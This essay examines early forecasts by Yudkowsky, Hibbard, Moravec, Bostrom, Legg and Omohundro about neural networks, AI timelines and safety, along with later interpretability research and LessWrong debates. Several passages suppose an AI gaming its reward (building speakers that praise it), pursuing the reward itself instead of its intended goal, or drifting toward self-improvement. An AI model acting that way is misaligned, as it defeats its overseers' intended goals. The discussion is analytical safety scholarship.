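Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) objected that Yudkowsky was imagining an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one, a distinction that even simple neural networks could learn. Yudkowsky replied that telling two pictures apart is trivial, since a program only has to check whether their pixels match. The issue, he argued, is whether the AI puts them in the categories its makers had in mind. He wrote that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake about the tanks.

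He also explained to Hibbard why opacity makes this worse. If the makers don't understand how an AI sorts its training examples, it may be using a very different method from theirs, and they will find out only when it encounters something new. This explains the connection between opacity and control more clearly than anything in the chapter's passage on neural networks.

In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) answered that people mostly agree about categories, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with them will learn to sort things as they do. In 2004 he had already replaced hard-wiring with a system that would keep learning from people's reactions. Yudkowsky thought the new design would fail too, perhaps by making tiny speakers that played "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard didn't think anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, and thought that making it "more likely" was about the best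 anyone could do.

Hibbard was closer to the truth about what an AI could learn. Today's language models can explain why a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person, and usually handle unfamiliar examples of the same kind just as well. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky described the real problem of Friendly AI as communication, because no training data could fully convey a category like "good." That view now looks too pessimistic about ordinary cases. His point about the galaxy-sized network is true if the network sees only the same 100 photographs, but developers gave their bigger networks vastly more training data.

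However, an AI can understand a category without adopting it as a goal. Hibbard assumed that rewarding agreement would produce an AI whose goal was to agree with people, when it might produce one whose goal was the reward, or something else that correlated with agreement during training. Yudkowsky was right to press him on this, and nobody has solved the problem.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hibbard expected much from neural networks in this argument. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that reinforcement learning, as he understood the term, was not adequate to produce intelligence. Hibbard disagreed, but he wrote that artificial networks without feedback were "certainly" inadequate, and he didn't want people to think he was advocating them. In *Magical Categories* Yudkowsky also mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. He wrote that people in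 the 1950s had thought AI might be that simple and had turned out to be wrong. Networks trained on records of games have since learned to play respectable chess without searching ahead, so the post's judgment about capability was poor, although its warning about safety was good.

### Forecast, warning or complaint?

Yudkowsky gave no date or probability for the nightmare scenario. He was warning about what could happen if researchers kept improving their techniques without thinking about Friendly AI. The warning relied on two claims about the neural networks of the time, that they were opaque and that nobody could easily fix this. He called the techniques powerful, so he can't have thought neural networks were useless. But he imagined people combining a catalog of techniques, and he didn't suggest that one of them would be mainly responsible for the result.

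He came closer to a forecast in the chapter's discussion of hardware. He wrote that better hardware reduces how much people need to understand to build an AI. Natural selection was the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence with an enormous amount of computation and no understanding. Faster computers would make it easier to combine "poorly understood techniques that work," but he saw no obvious reason they would help make an AI Friendly. He concluded that Moore's law was making it easier to succeed at AI and fail at Friendly AI, though "thankfully not easy."

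This claim has held up well, since developers did use huge amounts of hardware to make up for what they didn't understand. But Yudkowsky didn't expect this to be the main route to AI. In the same discussion, he called it "extremely questionable" to assume that large computers would be what made AI possible.

Yudkowsky also used the chapter to criticize method. He compared the early hope that backpropagation would produce intelligence to alchemy, and ended by calling for people to create AI as "the exact application of an exact art." When an academic collection reprinted the material as *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen cited the alchemy remark in his reply, as part of a history of overconfident claims about AI.

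But Yudkowsky used the comparison with alchemy to make a point about safety. He wrote that researchers might one day assemble an intelligent program from algorithms that worked for reasons they didn't understand, and then be as wrong about its friendliness as earlier researchers had been about their programs' intelligence. He clearly allowed that a poorly understood method might work.

Part of the nightmare has come true, in that the techniques are mature and powerful and most of the basic ones have been published. We still don't know whether people can use them to build a superhuman AI with good goals or would have to start again. Anyone who cites the passage as a prediction that deep learning would become the dominant approach is reading later events into it.

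### How opaque networks turned out to be

In November 2008 Yudkowsky called a trained network more analyzable than a logic program. This is compatible with the earlier remark that networks are opaque, because he was only comparing them with logic programs. Anyone with a network's weights can read every number in it, but reading them doesn't show how the network reaches a decision. A network could be more analyzable than a logic program like Cyc and still be much too opaque for the proofs he wanted.

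Researchers have spent years trying to make neural networks less opaque. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how they first looked for neurons that each stood for one concept, and didn't find them. In 2023 they had more success by assuming that a network represents concepts with combinations of neurons. This would let it represent far more concepts than it has neurons, since 10,000 neurons can form about 50 million pairs.

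By 2025 much of that optimism had gone. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A combination that seemed to mean "God" might also respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, these maps generally worked no better than simpler methods. Some standard scores couldn't reliably distinguish what a network had learned from patterns that also appear in networks with random weights.

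On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that individual neurons had been fairly understandable all along. One example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had treated it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata re-examined it and concluded that it detected V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activation.

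Cammarata examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes him as saying that about 90 percent of these had one main function, about 7 percent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. He now finds one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Mowshowitz warns against treating the jump from 1.7 to 90 percent as a like-for-like improvement. The models, the tools and the standard for what counts as understanding a neuron all differ.

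According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the Qwen3-32B figures preliminary, and has promised a technical companion paper. If the figures hold up, networks are less opaque than most researchers believed.

Knowing what each neuron does is still far from knowing what the network will do. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. He thinks Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose. He also points out that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. The policy writer Dean Ball was enthusiastic about Cammarata's essay but still wrote in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that interpretability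 was "very far from being solved." He explained that developers steer their models by prodding them and watching what happens, without really understanding why a particular prod works.

Yudkowsky's 2006 standard was much higher than the one these researchers are trying to meet. In a model with a million neurons, 2 percent is 20,000 neurons that nobody can explain, and a proof that the model's goals will survive its next rewrite would have to account for them. Yudkowsky wrote that networks could not "easily" be made transparent, and that is still true twenty years later, despite much better tools and far more money.

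## What did other people concerned with advanced AI expect at the time?

Statements about what "early safety thinkers expected" are often based on Yudkowsky alone. At least four other people wrote about very advanced AI in the same period: the roboticist Hans Moravec; the philosopher Nick Bostrom; Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind; and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist with a small company called Self-Aware Systems. They differed on when such AI would come and how people would build it. Bostrom and Legg both expected learning networks inspired by the brain to play a large part.

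### Forecasts from hardware

Moravec based his forecasts on the computing power needed to match the retina. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he estimated that the retina detects edges and motion at about a million points in each image and processes ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

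This estimate is for efficient, ordinary programs, so it doesn't depend on anyone using neural networks. It assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much useful work for its size as the retina, and that programmers could match that work as efficiently as they could match the retina's.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that AI improves about as fast as the computers available to researchers. He predicted that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s. The hardware arrived on time, since a graphics card that Nvidia launched in 2022 for about $1,600 performs roughly 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second. Moravec allowed more time for the robots themselves, and in *Rise of the Robots*, written around 1999, he expected machines of this speed to start rivaling human intelligence by 2050.

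Moravec had earlier been more optimistic, predicting in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, according to Scott Alexander's *Hans Moravec*. Hardware kept pace with his forecast, but AI didn't. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes why Moravec expected a delay by 1998. He thought the owners of the fastest computers would reserve them for prestigious work such as physics simulations, and AI researchers would have to wait until they could afford similar power themselves.

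Hanson questioned this argument in March 1998. He asked whether Moravec would fire most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest if progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer. AI companies have since given their researchers supercomputers, with great success.

In the same discussion, Moravec wrote that the founders of symbolic AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reach full intelligence by copying conscious thought, because most human intelligence is unconscious. He proposed building robots in stages that would roughly retrace the evolution of the brain.

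### Learning like a child

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom used Moravec's figure as a lower estimate of the computing power needed for human-level AI. His upper estimate assumed that a computer would have to simulate every neuron. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 connections each, and each connection carries about 100 signals a second, each of perhaps 5 bits. Multiplying these gives 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If computer speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years longer to use such machines.

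For the software, Bostrom mentioned Cyc but doubted it would convince any skeptic that superintelligence might be near. He preferred machines that would learn as a child does, by interacting with adults and objects. He imagined an artificial neural network that received steady input from cameras and microphones and acted through robot limbs.

Bostrom's main evidence was the flexibility of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area learned to respond to visual features. People who have been blind since early childhood can use their visual cortex to read Braille. If the same tissue can learn to handle sight, sound or touch, then a few general learning rules might account for most of what the cortex does, and AI developers would have relatively little to copy. Bostrom made a "wild guess" that neuroscientists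 would know enough for this by about 2012.

This is a much better argument than the one Yudkowsky called voodoo, because it depends on evidence about how brains learn.

Bostrom doubted that backpropagation was the right learning rule. He wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well," because training times rose steeply. It also needed an error signal for every output, and he didn't see where that would come from outside a few specialized tasks. He thought a combination of Hebb's rule and learning from rewards was more promising.

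He was wrong about backpropagation. AlexNet had about 650,000 neurons, and language models have since become far larger. Ordinary text also turned out to supply the error signals without anyone having to label it, because the next token is always the right answer. If a model gives that token a probability of 37 percent, the error for that output is 0.37 − 1 = −0.63, and the error for every other token is the probability the model gave it.

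Bostrom predicted well what large, general-purpose learning networks could do, but he picked the wrong way to train them. AlexNet's success in 2012 doesn't confirm the date he predicted, because it owed little to the neuroscience of the intervening years.

Bostrom also had a better answer than Yudkowsky to people who thought AI's past failures counted against it. He quoted Moravec's observation that AI budgets had shrunk as fast as computers got cheaper. Researchers used $10 million machines in the 1960s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, so for decades they had only about a million instructions per second, roughly the power of an insect's brain. That was a hundred-millionth of even the lower estimate for a human brain. Their failures were therefore very weak evidence about what would happen on adequate hardware.

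Bostrom also wrote about a question that Hanson and Yudkowsky later disputed, whether AIs could share what they knew. He expected that one AI could load another's "synaptic weight-matrix" and immediately perform just as well, without repeating the training. He thought that whether people could combine the best parts of several AIs would depend on how standardized the parts were. He thanked Hanson for suggestions in the acknowledgments.

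Bostrom's "How Long Before Superintelligence?" outlines the case for believing that superhuman AI will arrive in the first third of the century. In a postscript of 12 March 2008, eight months before the foom debate, he explained that he had meant only to set out the case in favor. All things considered, he gave less than a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by 2033. People who quote the paper's abstract can easily mistake it for a confident forecast.

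### Legg's forecast of 2025

In June 2008 Legg was much less definite about neural networks than his later career might suggest. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), mostly studied AIXI, an idealized agent with unlimited computing power. The last chapter discussed three possible routes to real intelligent machines: scaling down a theory such as AIXI, simulating a brain, and artificial evolution. Legg listed neural networks alongside Bayesian networks, reasoning engines and other techniques, any of which might suddenly advance. He gave no date, and wrote that nobody could predict when a theoretical breakthrough would come.

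On brain simulation, he used the same kind of evidence as Bostrom, including a ferret experiment. He added that the builders wouldn't need to understand how the whole brain works, as long as they reproduced its basic units faithfully and connected them properly. He estimated the brain's computing power at about 10¹⁶ operations per second, and thought that if this was 100 times too low, the necessary supercomputers would arrive ten years later.

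Eighteen months later, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from the end of 2009, Legg wrote that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AI in 2025. He had now worked out a probability distribution, in which the most likely year was still 2025 and the average was 2028. He was 90 percent confident that it would happen between 2018 and 2036.

He based part of his reasoning on hardware, noting that a desktop computer with two good graphics cards could already perform about 10¹³ operations per second, a tenth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Weaker graphics cards had trained large deep belief networks, the type Hinton introduced in 2006, about 100 times as fast as an ordinary processor. AlexNet's developers used such cards with great success less than three years later.

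But Legg thought computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He didn't conclude that researchers should simply build bigger networks, and on this point he was closer to Yudkowsky than to the developers who later scaled up language models.

He looked for those algorithms partly in the brain, which he called a "fairly sensible looking AGI design." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities like a person's.) He was excited by evidence that the brain uses temporal difference learning, which adjusts each prediction of future reward toward the reward received plus the next prediction. For example, if an animal expects a total reward of 5, then gets 1 and expects 6 more, it should raise its original estimate toward 7, ignoring any discount for delay.

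The cortex seemed much harder, and Legg doubted that neuroscientists studying it would help AI developers much for at least five years. He guessed instead that within ten years, deep belief networks and several other machine learning methods would produce something able to fill the cortex's role.

Legg's guess about the cortex was the most specific endorsement of deep learning by any of these four writers. He was right about the general kind of system, since GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a many-layered network that predicts sequences of text. But GPT-2 used none of the several methods Legg named, so he didn't anticipate its design.

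In the comments, Carl Shulman, who had contributed guest posts to the foom debate, challenged Legg's confidence. He wrote that other people with similar knowledge disagreed about the date, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before assigning 90 percent probability to an 18-year window. Legg replied that very few people followed AI, theoretical neuroscience and computing trends together, and that the ones he had asked mostly agreed with him. He admitted this was probably a biased sample. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an MIT cognitive scientist, who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered, and then dismissed most cognitive science as shaky and speculative.

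Shulman's objection was sound whether or not the forecast comes true, because a few like-minded colleagues are a poor reason for such confidence. Legg's timing has still held up fairly well. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he now gives even odds that an AI agent will be able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do by 2028. He expects an AI that covers the whole range of human thinking to take another three to six years. By his current estimate, 2025 was somewhat early, but 2028, the average of his 2009 distribution, is still his even-odds date for the weaker version.

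### Drives in any design

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) avoided the question of which method would succeed. He argued that certain tendencies will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" unless their builders explicitly counteract them. For example, a system that pursues a goal will tend to improve itself, because an improved version would achieve more of the goal.

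He also argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the system chooses the action with the highest expected value. The standard argument is that a system with inconsistent preferences can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent to exchange what it has for something it prefers. After three exchanges, it has what it started with and three cents less. If it can edit itself, it has a reason to remove the inconsistency.

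Omohundro made a stronger claim in a talk at the AGI-08 conference (transcript published under the same title; Omohundro, 2009). He said that almost every sufficiently powerful system, including all those discussed at the conference, would converge on one architecture through learning and self-improvement.

Omohundro's paper names neural networks among the kinds of AI it covers, along with theorem provers and expert systems. Omohundro knew the field well. His site, Self-Aware Systems, lists an earlier talk on efficient algorithms with neural network behavior and one from 1992 on learning to recognize images and grammar. But his argument gives no reason to expect neural networks to do better or worse than other kinds of AI, and it doesn't predict when advanced AI will arrive.

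Despite the phrase "any design," the argument applies only to systems that pursue goals and can change themselves. A network that only reads handwritten digits does neither, however accurate it is. Today's language models also haven't turned into programs with explicit utility functions. Omohundro could answer that they aren't advanced enough yet, which makes the prediction hard to test. His paper can fairly be cited as a safety claim that includes neural networks, but the idea that it forecast trained networks coming first was read into it later.

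### Who was worried about safety?

Moravec was forecasting, and he regarded intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. The other three all wrote about danger, though to very different extents.

Bostrom's 1998 paper has only one paragraph on the danger of superintelligence. He wrote that people disagreed about whether "suitable programming" could guarantee that a superintelligence would be harmless, and he expected people to build one even if nobody could guarantee this. Danger was Omohundro's whole subject, since he wanted to show that an AI with a harmless-looking goal could still do harm.

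Legg ended his thesis by asking whether building intelligent machines was a good idea, and called for serious work on the question immediately. He described the Singularity Institute as perhaps the leading organization in the area, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. In October 2009 he closed a talk in London with a slide about a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s. Wood (2009) wrote in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that the slide deserved a lot of attention, though he admitted it might be unfair to focus on it.

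But Legg disagreed with the institute's approach as he understood it. In 2009 he argued that relying entirely on one project to build a provably correct system meant almost certain failure. He preferred to fund several promising teams and develop general safety ideas in the background, then prioritize making one team's design as safe as possible when that team began to make serious progress. Yudkowsky had warned in 2006 that nobody could add Friendly AI to a finished design. Legg wanted to start the main safety effort before the design was finished, but after it had begun to work.

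Neither Bostrom's paper nor Legg's thesis connects the danger with the opacity of neural networks. Legg even said that one advantage of brain simulation was that the builders wouldn't have to understand the result. Yudkowsky's warning about opacity therefore shouldn't be credited to early safety thinkers as a group.

### Was everyone except Legg wrong?

In 2023 Gwern wrote that everyone except Legg had been wrong about the prospects and timing of deep learning, and that even Legg had been wrong about important things. Gwern recalled that neural networks were unimpressive in 2008, when even their enthusiasts could point to little beyond networks that read handwritten digits.

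| Writer and date | Forecast | Expected route | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap hardware matching the brain in the 2020s | Robots developed in stages | Estimate doesn't depend on them |
| Bostrom, 1998 and 2008 | Under 50% for superintelligence by 2033 | Copying how the brain learns | Central, but not with backpropagation |
| Legg, June 2008 | No date | Theory, brain simulation or evolution | One technique among many |
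| Legg, December 2009 | Human-level AI, most likely in 2025 | Reinforcement learning plus a substitute for the cortex | Deep belief networks named as a likely source |
| Omohundro, 2008 | No date | Any | Treated like other designs |

In 2007 and 2008, LeCun was right about the prospects of deep networks, though he didn't say when they would succeed. Under Legg's 2009 post, a commenter named Tim Tyler pointed out that his own estimate from October 2008 gave the same year as Legg's. Legg stands out because he both gave a date and named deep networks as a likely part of the solution, though he did so a year after the foom debate.

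Gwern had been more generous in 2020, when *The Scaling Hypothesis* listed Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, as well as Legg, among the few who saw deep learning coming. By 2023 Gwern thought that Moravec had paid too little attention to training and generally expected things too early, and that Amodei had joined the field relatively late. The criticism of Moravec is fair, since his estimate covers running a mind but not training one. Gwern doesn't claim to have done better, and admits in the 2020 essay that in 2004 the idea of reaching intelligence by scaling up networks had sounded like numerology.

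Gwern attributes Legg's forecast half to hardware trends and half to excitement about neuroscience. This matches the 2009 post, except that Legg expected machine learning, not neuroscience, to provide a substitute for the cortex. Hardware trends were the better reason, because transformers owe very little to discoveries about the brain, although reinforcement learning did become an important part of training.

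Legg's emphasis on algorithms may also have affected what DeepMind built. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* borrows Legg's 2009 phrases about searching for "the right algorithms" to explain why OpenAI developed GPT-3 and DeepMind didn't. In Gwern's account, DeepMind was trying to reproduce the brain one module at a time, while OpenAI took a simple network that already worked and made it over a hundred times larger.

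## Did Yudkowsky say that neural networks would fail?

Gwern judged that nearly everyone, including Yudkowsky, was wrong about deep learning, but readers disagree about what Yudkowsky got wrong. He never wrote in his 2007 and 2008 posts that neural networks would fail, though some readers think he predicted it. He also didn't write as if he expected them to succeed, and a few of his remarks rule out the way they did succeed.

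LessWrong commenters argued about this at length in 2022 and 2023, partly because they wanted to know how far to trust Yudkowsky's current warnings about AI.

### "Aged very very poorly"

One argument took place in the comments on *The Outside the Box Box*, which Yudkowsky (2007) posted on 12 October 2007, five years before AlexNet. A reader wrote that the opening, which mocks the excitement about neural networks, had aged "very very poorly." The reader thought Yudkowsky had dismissed networks because so many people were already promoting them, and suspected that this was why AlphaGo, DeepMind's first champion Go program, had surprised people in AI safety.

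A defender replied that the networks people were promoting in 2007 did not produce AlphaGo, and that almost all the difficulty was in finding the right design and getting computers fast enough to train it. The defender thought Yudkowsky's advice about originality was still sound, but his example was badly timed. They added that "we need faster computers" would have looked pretty good if it had been everyone's stock idea in 2007.

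Another commenter pointed out that these were often the same idea. Someone who thinks networks are like brains may well expect a network the size of a human brain to have human abilities. The commenter thought this common view had aged quite well. That is a strong reply, since Bostrom had published a careful version of the view in 1998.

The same commenter accused Yudkowsky of misreading an old forecast himself. Yudkowsky had written that Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, the date Scott Alexander also gives. The commenter found that Moravec had predicted human equivalence in 40 years, or about 2028, in the relevant section of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. Moravec expected the fastest supercomputer to match a brain in 2010, and Yudkowsky had assumed that AI would have to follow immediately. Another reader thought Moravec's graph was ambiguous. If the commenter is right, Yudkowsky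 turned an implication of Moravec's forecast into a prediction, which is what Yudkowsky's defenders say critics do with his writing.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued for the simpler conclusion that Yudkowsky was wrong. He said that part of the post makes fun of people who were excited about neural networks, which then did extremely well. The defender called this simplistic and cited the running robot with about 20 neurons, which Yudkowsky had admired in another post. A third commenter noted that the robot's builders understood every neuron. The example shows that Yudkowsky didn't object to neural networks as such, but not that he expected much from large trained ones.

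Turner then collected several quotations, including the jibe about three decades, the voodoo doll and "I'm no fan of neurons," and asked readers how strongly each hypothesis, "he expects [networks] to work" or "he doesn't," would predict each one. Turner also asked whether anyone who foresaw the modern revolution could have written them, though the defender had never claimed that Yudkowsky foresaw it.

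By the end they agreed on a lot. The defender accepted the quotations as evidence against Yudkowsky's taste in research, at least about what would work, if not necessarily about what could be made safe. Turner changed "this post" to "part of this post" and agreed that the networks of 2007 were not enough by themselves. But Turner didn't find that very interesting, because nobody who believed in networks expected general intelligence from experiments already tried. They were betting on where the research could go. Turner was right, and this is the biggest weakness in the claim that Yudkowsky was only criticizing the networks of his time.

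### Birds, balloons and brains

The argument resumed in 2023 in the comments under a long critique by Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher much more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Pope was responding to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had argued that AI would almost certainly end humanity.

Pope recalled that learning theorists once had good-sounding reasons why deep learning couldn't work. They expected large networks to memorize their training examples and do badly on anything new, and they were completely wrong. To Pope, the voodoo doll passage seemed to put Yudkowsky in the same camp. Pope introduced the passage as an explanation of why Yudkowsky didn't expect intelligence to emerge from neural networks, "or more precisely," why Yudkowsky rejected an analogy with the brain as a reason to expect it.

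The correction after "or more precisely" matters because it changes a claim about what neural networks can do into a claim about an argument. The theorists had named a specific defect that would make large networks fail, but Yudkowsky named none in the passage. He only denied that looking like a brain would make a network think.

Turner defended the harsher reading with an analogy to flight. Yudkowsky had written that nobody should expect a network to think unless it was as similar to human brains as human brains are to one another. Turner argued that, by the same reasoning, nobody should expect a machine to fly unless it is as similar to a bird as birds are to one another, and airplanes show that this is false.

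Rafael Harth answered that Yudkowsky had used airplanes to make the same point in *Failure By Analogy*. This is a good reason to read the sentence about brains narrowly, as a claim that a loose resemblance proves nothing. Someone who believed that only near-copies of brains could think is unlikely to have praised machines that fly without flapping. But Harth's answer doesn't defend Yudkowsky's separate prediction that nobody would design AI without being able to explain how their algorithm produced intelligence.

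Another commenter challenged that demand for understanding. Yudkowsky had said in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* that people who want to build a flying machine need the concept of lift. The commenter replied that the Montgolfier brothers built a working hot-air balloon while believing that smoke, not heat, made it rise. They had watched fabric float over a fire, and they could build, test and try again. Deep learning developed in much the same way, with many experiments and no settled theory.

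The commenter concluded that Yudkowsky was projecting "confident doubt" that networks would reach intelligence without a deep theory. Someone pointed out that, of Yudkowsky's five proposals for building AI without understanding it, he had guaranteed that two would succeed but hadn't said the others would fail. The commenter conceded having underemphasized this, but still thought the tone was extremely skeptical. The commenter didn't blame Yudkowsky for the mistake, only people who stretched his words until he was "technically not wrong" in some uninteresting sense. David Johnston replied that he had read the passage as saying something uninteresting, with slightly negative feeling about neural nets.

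Both had a point. A writer who says something vague in a scornful tone shouldn't get credit later because the literal words were compatible with the outcome, but vague words can't count as a definite forecast that failed. Yudkowsky's tone is evidence of what he believed, though weaker evidence than a statement would have been.

One reader offered a more technical defense, that Yudkowsky may have doubted only that running a fixed algorithm on a huge network could produce intelligence, not that training one could. This is unlikely, because he had explained backpropagation in detail three weeks before he published the five proposals, and any serious neural network program in 2008 involved training.

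Turner eventually admitted presenting interpretations of Yudkowsky as Yudkowsky's own claims, and edited the comments to fix this. But Turner was mainly concerned with what Yudkowsky says now. In a debate with Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander had asked whether developers could give an AI the same size, structure and training data as a human brain, and get a mind that learned "don't steal" instead of "don't get caught." Yudkowsky thought they obviously couldn't. This sounded to Turner like the voodoo doll again, since Yudkowsky seemed to assume that AI would lack human values because it wasn't enough like a human.

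Harth replied that Yudkowsky was now talking about alignment, not about whether networks work. But Harth granted that he had never really understood from the published conversations why the approach was doomed. An error about what networks can do doesn't refute a claim about what they will value, but if the two claims rest on similar reasoning, readers can fairly ask for a more detailed mechanism for the claim about values.

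### Did he get only the timing wrong?

Gwern gave a more favorable account of Yudkowsky in 2023. A LessWrong user had contrasted the 2008 posts with Yudkowsky's 2023 TED talk, in which he guessed that AI smarter than humanity was "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers" away. The user asked when and why Yudkowsky had changed his mind about neural networks.

Gwern answered that Yudkowsky had never denied that neural nets could work. In Gwern's account, Yudkowsky objected mainly that they were black boxes and would be insanely difficult to make safe compared with systems designed to be mathematically tractable from the start. Yudkowsky was wrong about the timing, as were Gwern and nearly everyone else on LessWrong who had looked at neural nets.

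Yudkowsky believed that neural networks could solve useful problems, since he praised backpropagation for solving many of them. When another LessWrong commenter wrote that he had been wrong to think deep learning "couldn't ever scale to AGI," someone reasonably asked for a link, as no sentence in his 2007 and 2008 posts says that networks could never produce a mind. But he did say that builders would fail unless they met conditions that the builders of today's systems never met, a claim that Gwern's summary leaves out.

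Gwern described opacity as Yudkowsky's main objection to neural networks. That description fits the "nightmare scenario" of the 2006 chapter and the line about slaughtering orphans in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. It doesn't fit the posts that critics quote most, in which Yudkowsky mainly complained about hype and bad analogies. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* he even called networks more analyzable than logic programs.

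Gwern's claim about timing is the hardest to check. If Yudkowsky got only the timing wrong, he must have expected networks to reach general intelligence, but later than they did. He never wrote this in 2007 or 2008, and he gave no date for neural networks to compare with the outcome.

Gwern also wrote that Yudkowsky had admitted the error, but didn't quote the admission. Yudkowsky did make a relevant one on Lex Fridman's podcast on 30 March 2023, when he said that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought the technology would scale to. He was wrong about capability as much as timing, because he had expected the method to stop improving at a lower level. But he was talking about his expectations for language models, so we can't tell from this what he thought in 2008.

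Some of his other statements from those years suggest that he still doubted the current methods long after AlexNet. In December 2021, he argued that if AI took until 2050 to arrive, some big new idea would probably have replaced the neural networks of 2021. He also accepted that developers might still be using something very similar to them if the world ended in 2025. Harth read this as pessimism about neural networks that didn't rule out their reaching general intelligence, and that reading seems right.

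Pope also found an error in what Yudkowsky said about how hard neural networks are to get working. In a discussion with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky assumed that generative adversarial networks had not worked on the first try. These are pairs of networks in which one makes images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says he got them working in less than a day. One of Yudkowsky's defenders agreed that this counted against him, but reported hearing that many people had tried similar ideas before Goodfellow and failed.

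### A prediction he might have kept to himself

The defender in the first argument also thought that even if Yudkowsky had known what neural networks would become, he would probably have left it out of his public writing. Yudkowsky considered such systems hard to make safe, which gave him a reason not to promote them. Harth raised the same possibility. If it is true, we would have to score everything Yudkowsky wrote differently.

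Yudkowsky could have recorded a prediction in 2008 without revealing it. He could have written, "Large neural networks will reach human-level intelligence before any other method," added a long random number so that nobody could guess the text, and run it all through a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short fingerprint, typically 64 characters long. Changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work backward from the fingerprint to the text. If he had posted the fingerprint in 2008 and the text and number in 2023, anyone could have checked that they matched.

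A dated email or a colleague's notes from the time would be good evidence too. The prediction would have to be specific, and he would have to show that it was the only one he made. Otherwise someone could publish cryptographic hashes of ten incompatible forecasts and later reveal only the one that came true.

Turner asked for this kind of record and was unimpressed by the suggestion without one. If Yudkowsky wanted to keep people away from neural networks, the safest course was not to mention them. Instead, he mocked them in post after post. This drew attention to them, and it would have been dishonest if he secretly believed in them. Secrecy is also hard to reconcile with the 2006 chapter, in which he publicly listed neural networks among the techniques that had grown in power.

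Turner and the defender disagreed about whether the lack of a record should count against Yudkowsky. Turner argued that if finding a hidden correct prediction would have raised our opinion of him, finding none has to lower it. This is true, but the effect can be small. Suppose we start with a 10 percent chance that he privately expected networks to succeed, and a 30 percent chance that he would have left a record if he did. The chance that he expected success and left no record is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, and the chance that he didn't expect success is 0.9. Finding no record therefore lowers the probability that he expected success from 10 percent to 0.07/0.97, or about 7 percent.

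The defender preferred a scoring system that takes points only from people who make wrong predictions. That is a reasonable way to treat people who said nothing, but Yudkowsky would still lose points for whatever he got wrong in print. And no sensible system can give him points for a forecast that nobody can read, because anyone could claim the same credit.

We should be equally strict with unrecorded evidence against him. The user who prompted Gwern's comment remembered Yudkowsky saying, in a Facebook discussion between 2014 and 2017, that the success of deep learning had changed his mind somewhat, but that he still didn't think it was the royal road to general AI. The user couldn't remember which group. The memory is plausible and consistent with Yudkowsky's doubts in 2021, but we can't establish what he thought in 2015, let alone in 2008, from a paraphrase of a lost post.

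### How much the quotations prove

Turner was right to ask how well different beliefs predict the quotations. But "he doesn't expect networks to work" could describe someone who expects networks to fail or someone with no firm view. The quotations are evidence against Yudkowsky having expected success, but they are much weaker evidence about whether he expected failure or had no firm view.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that before reading anything, we think the three beliefs are equally likely. Suppose also that the probability of Yudkowsky making a given scornful remark about networks is 60 percent if he expected them to fail, 40 percent if he had no firm view, and 10 percent if he expected them to succeed. After we read one such remark, the odds of the three beliefs are 6 : 4 : 1.

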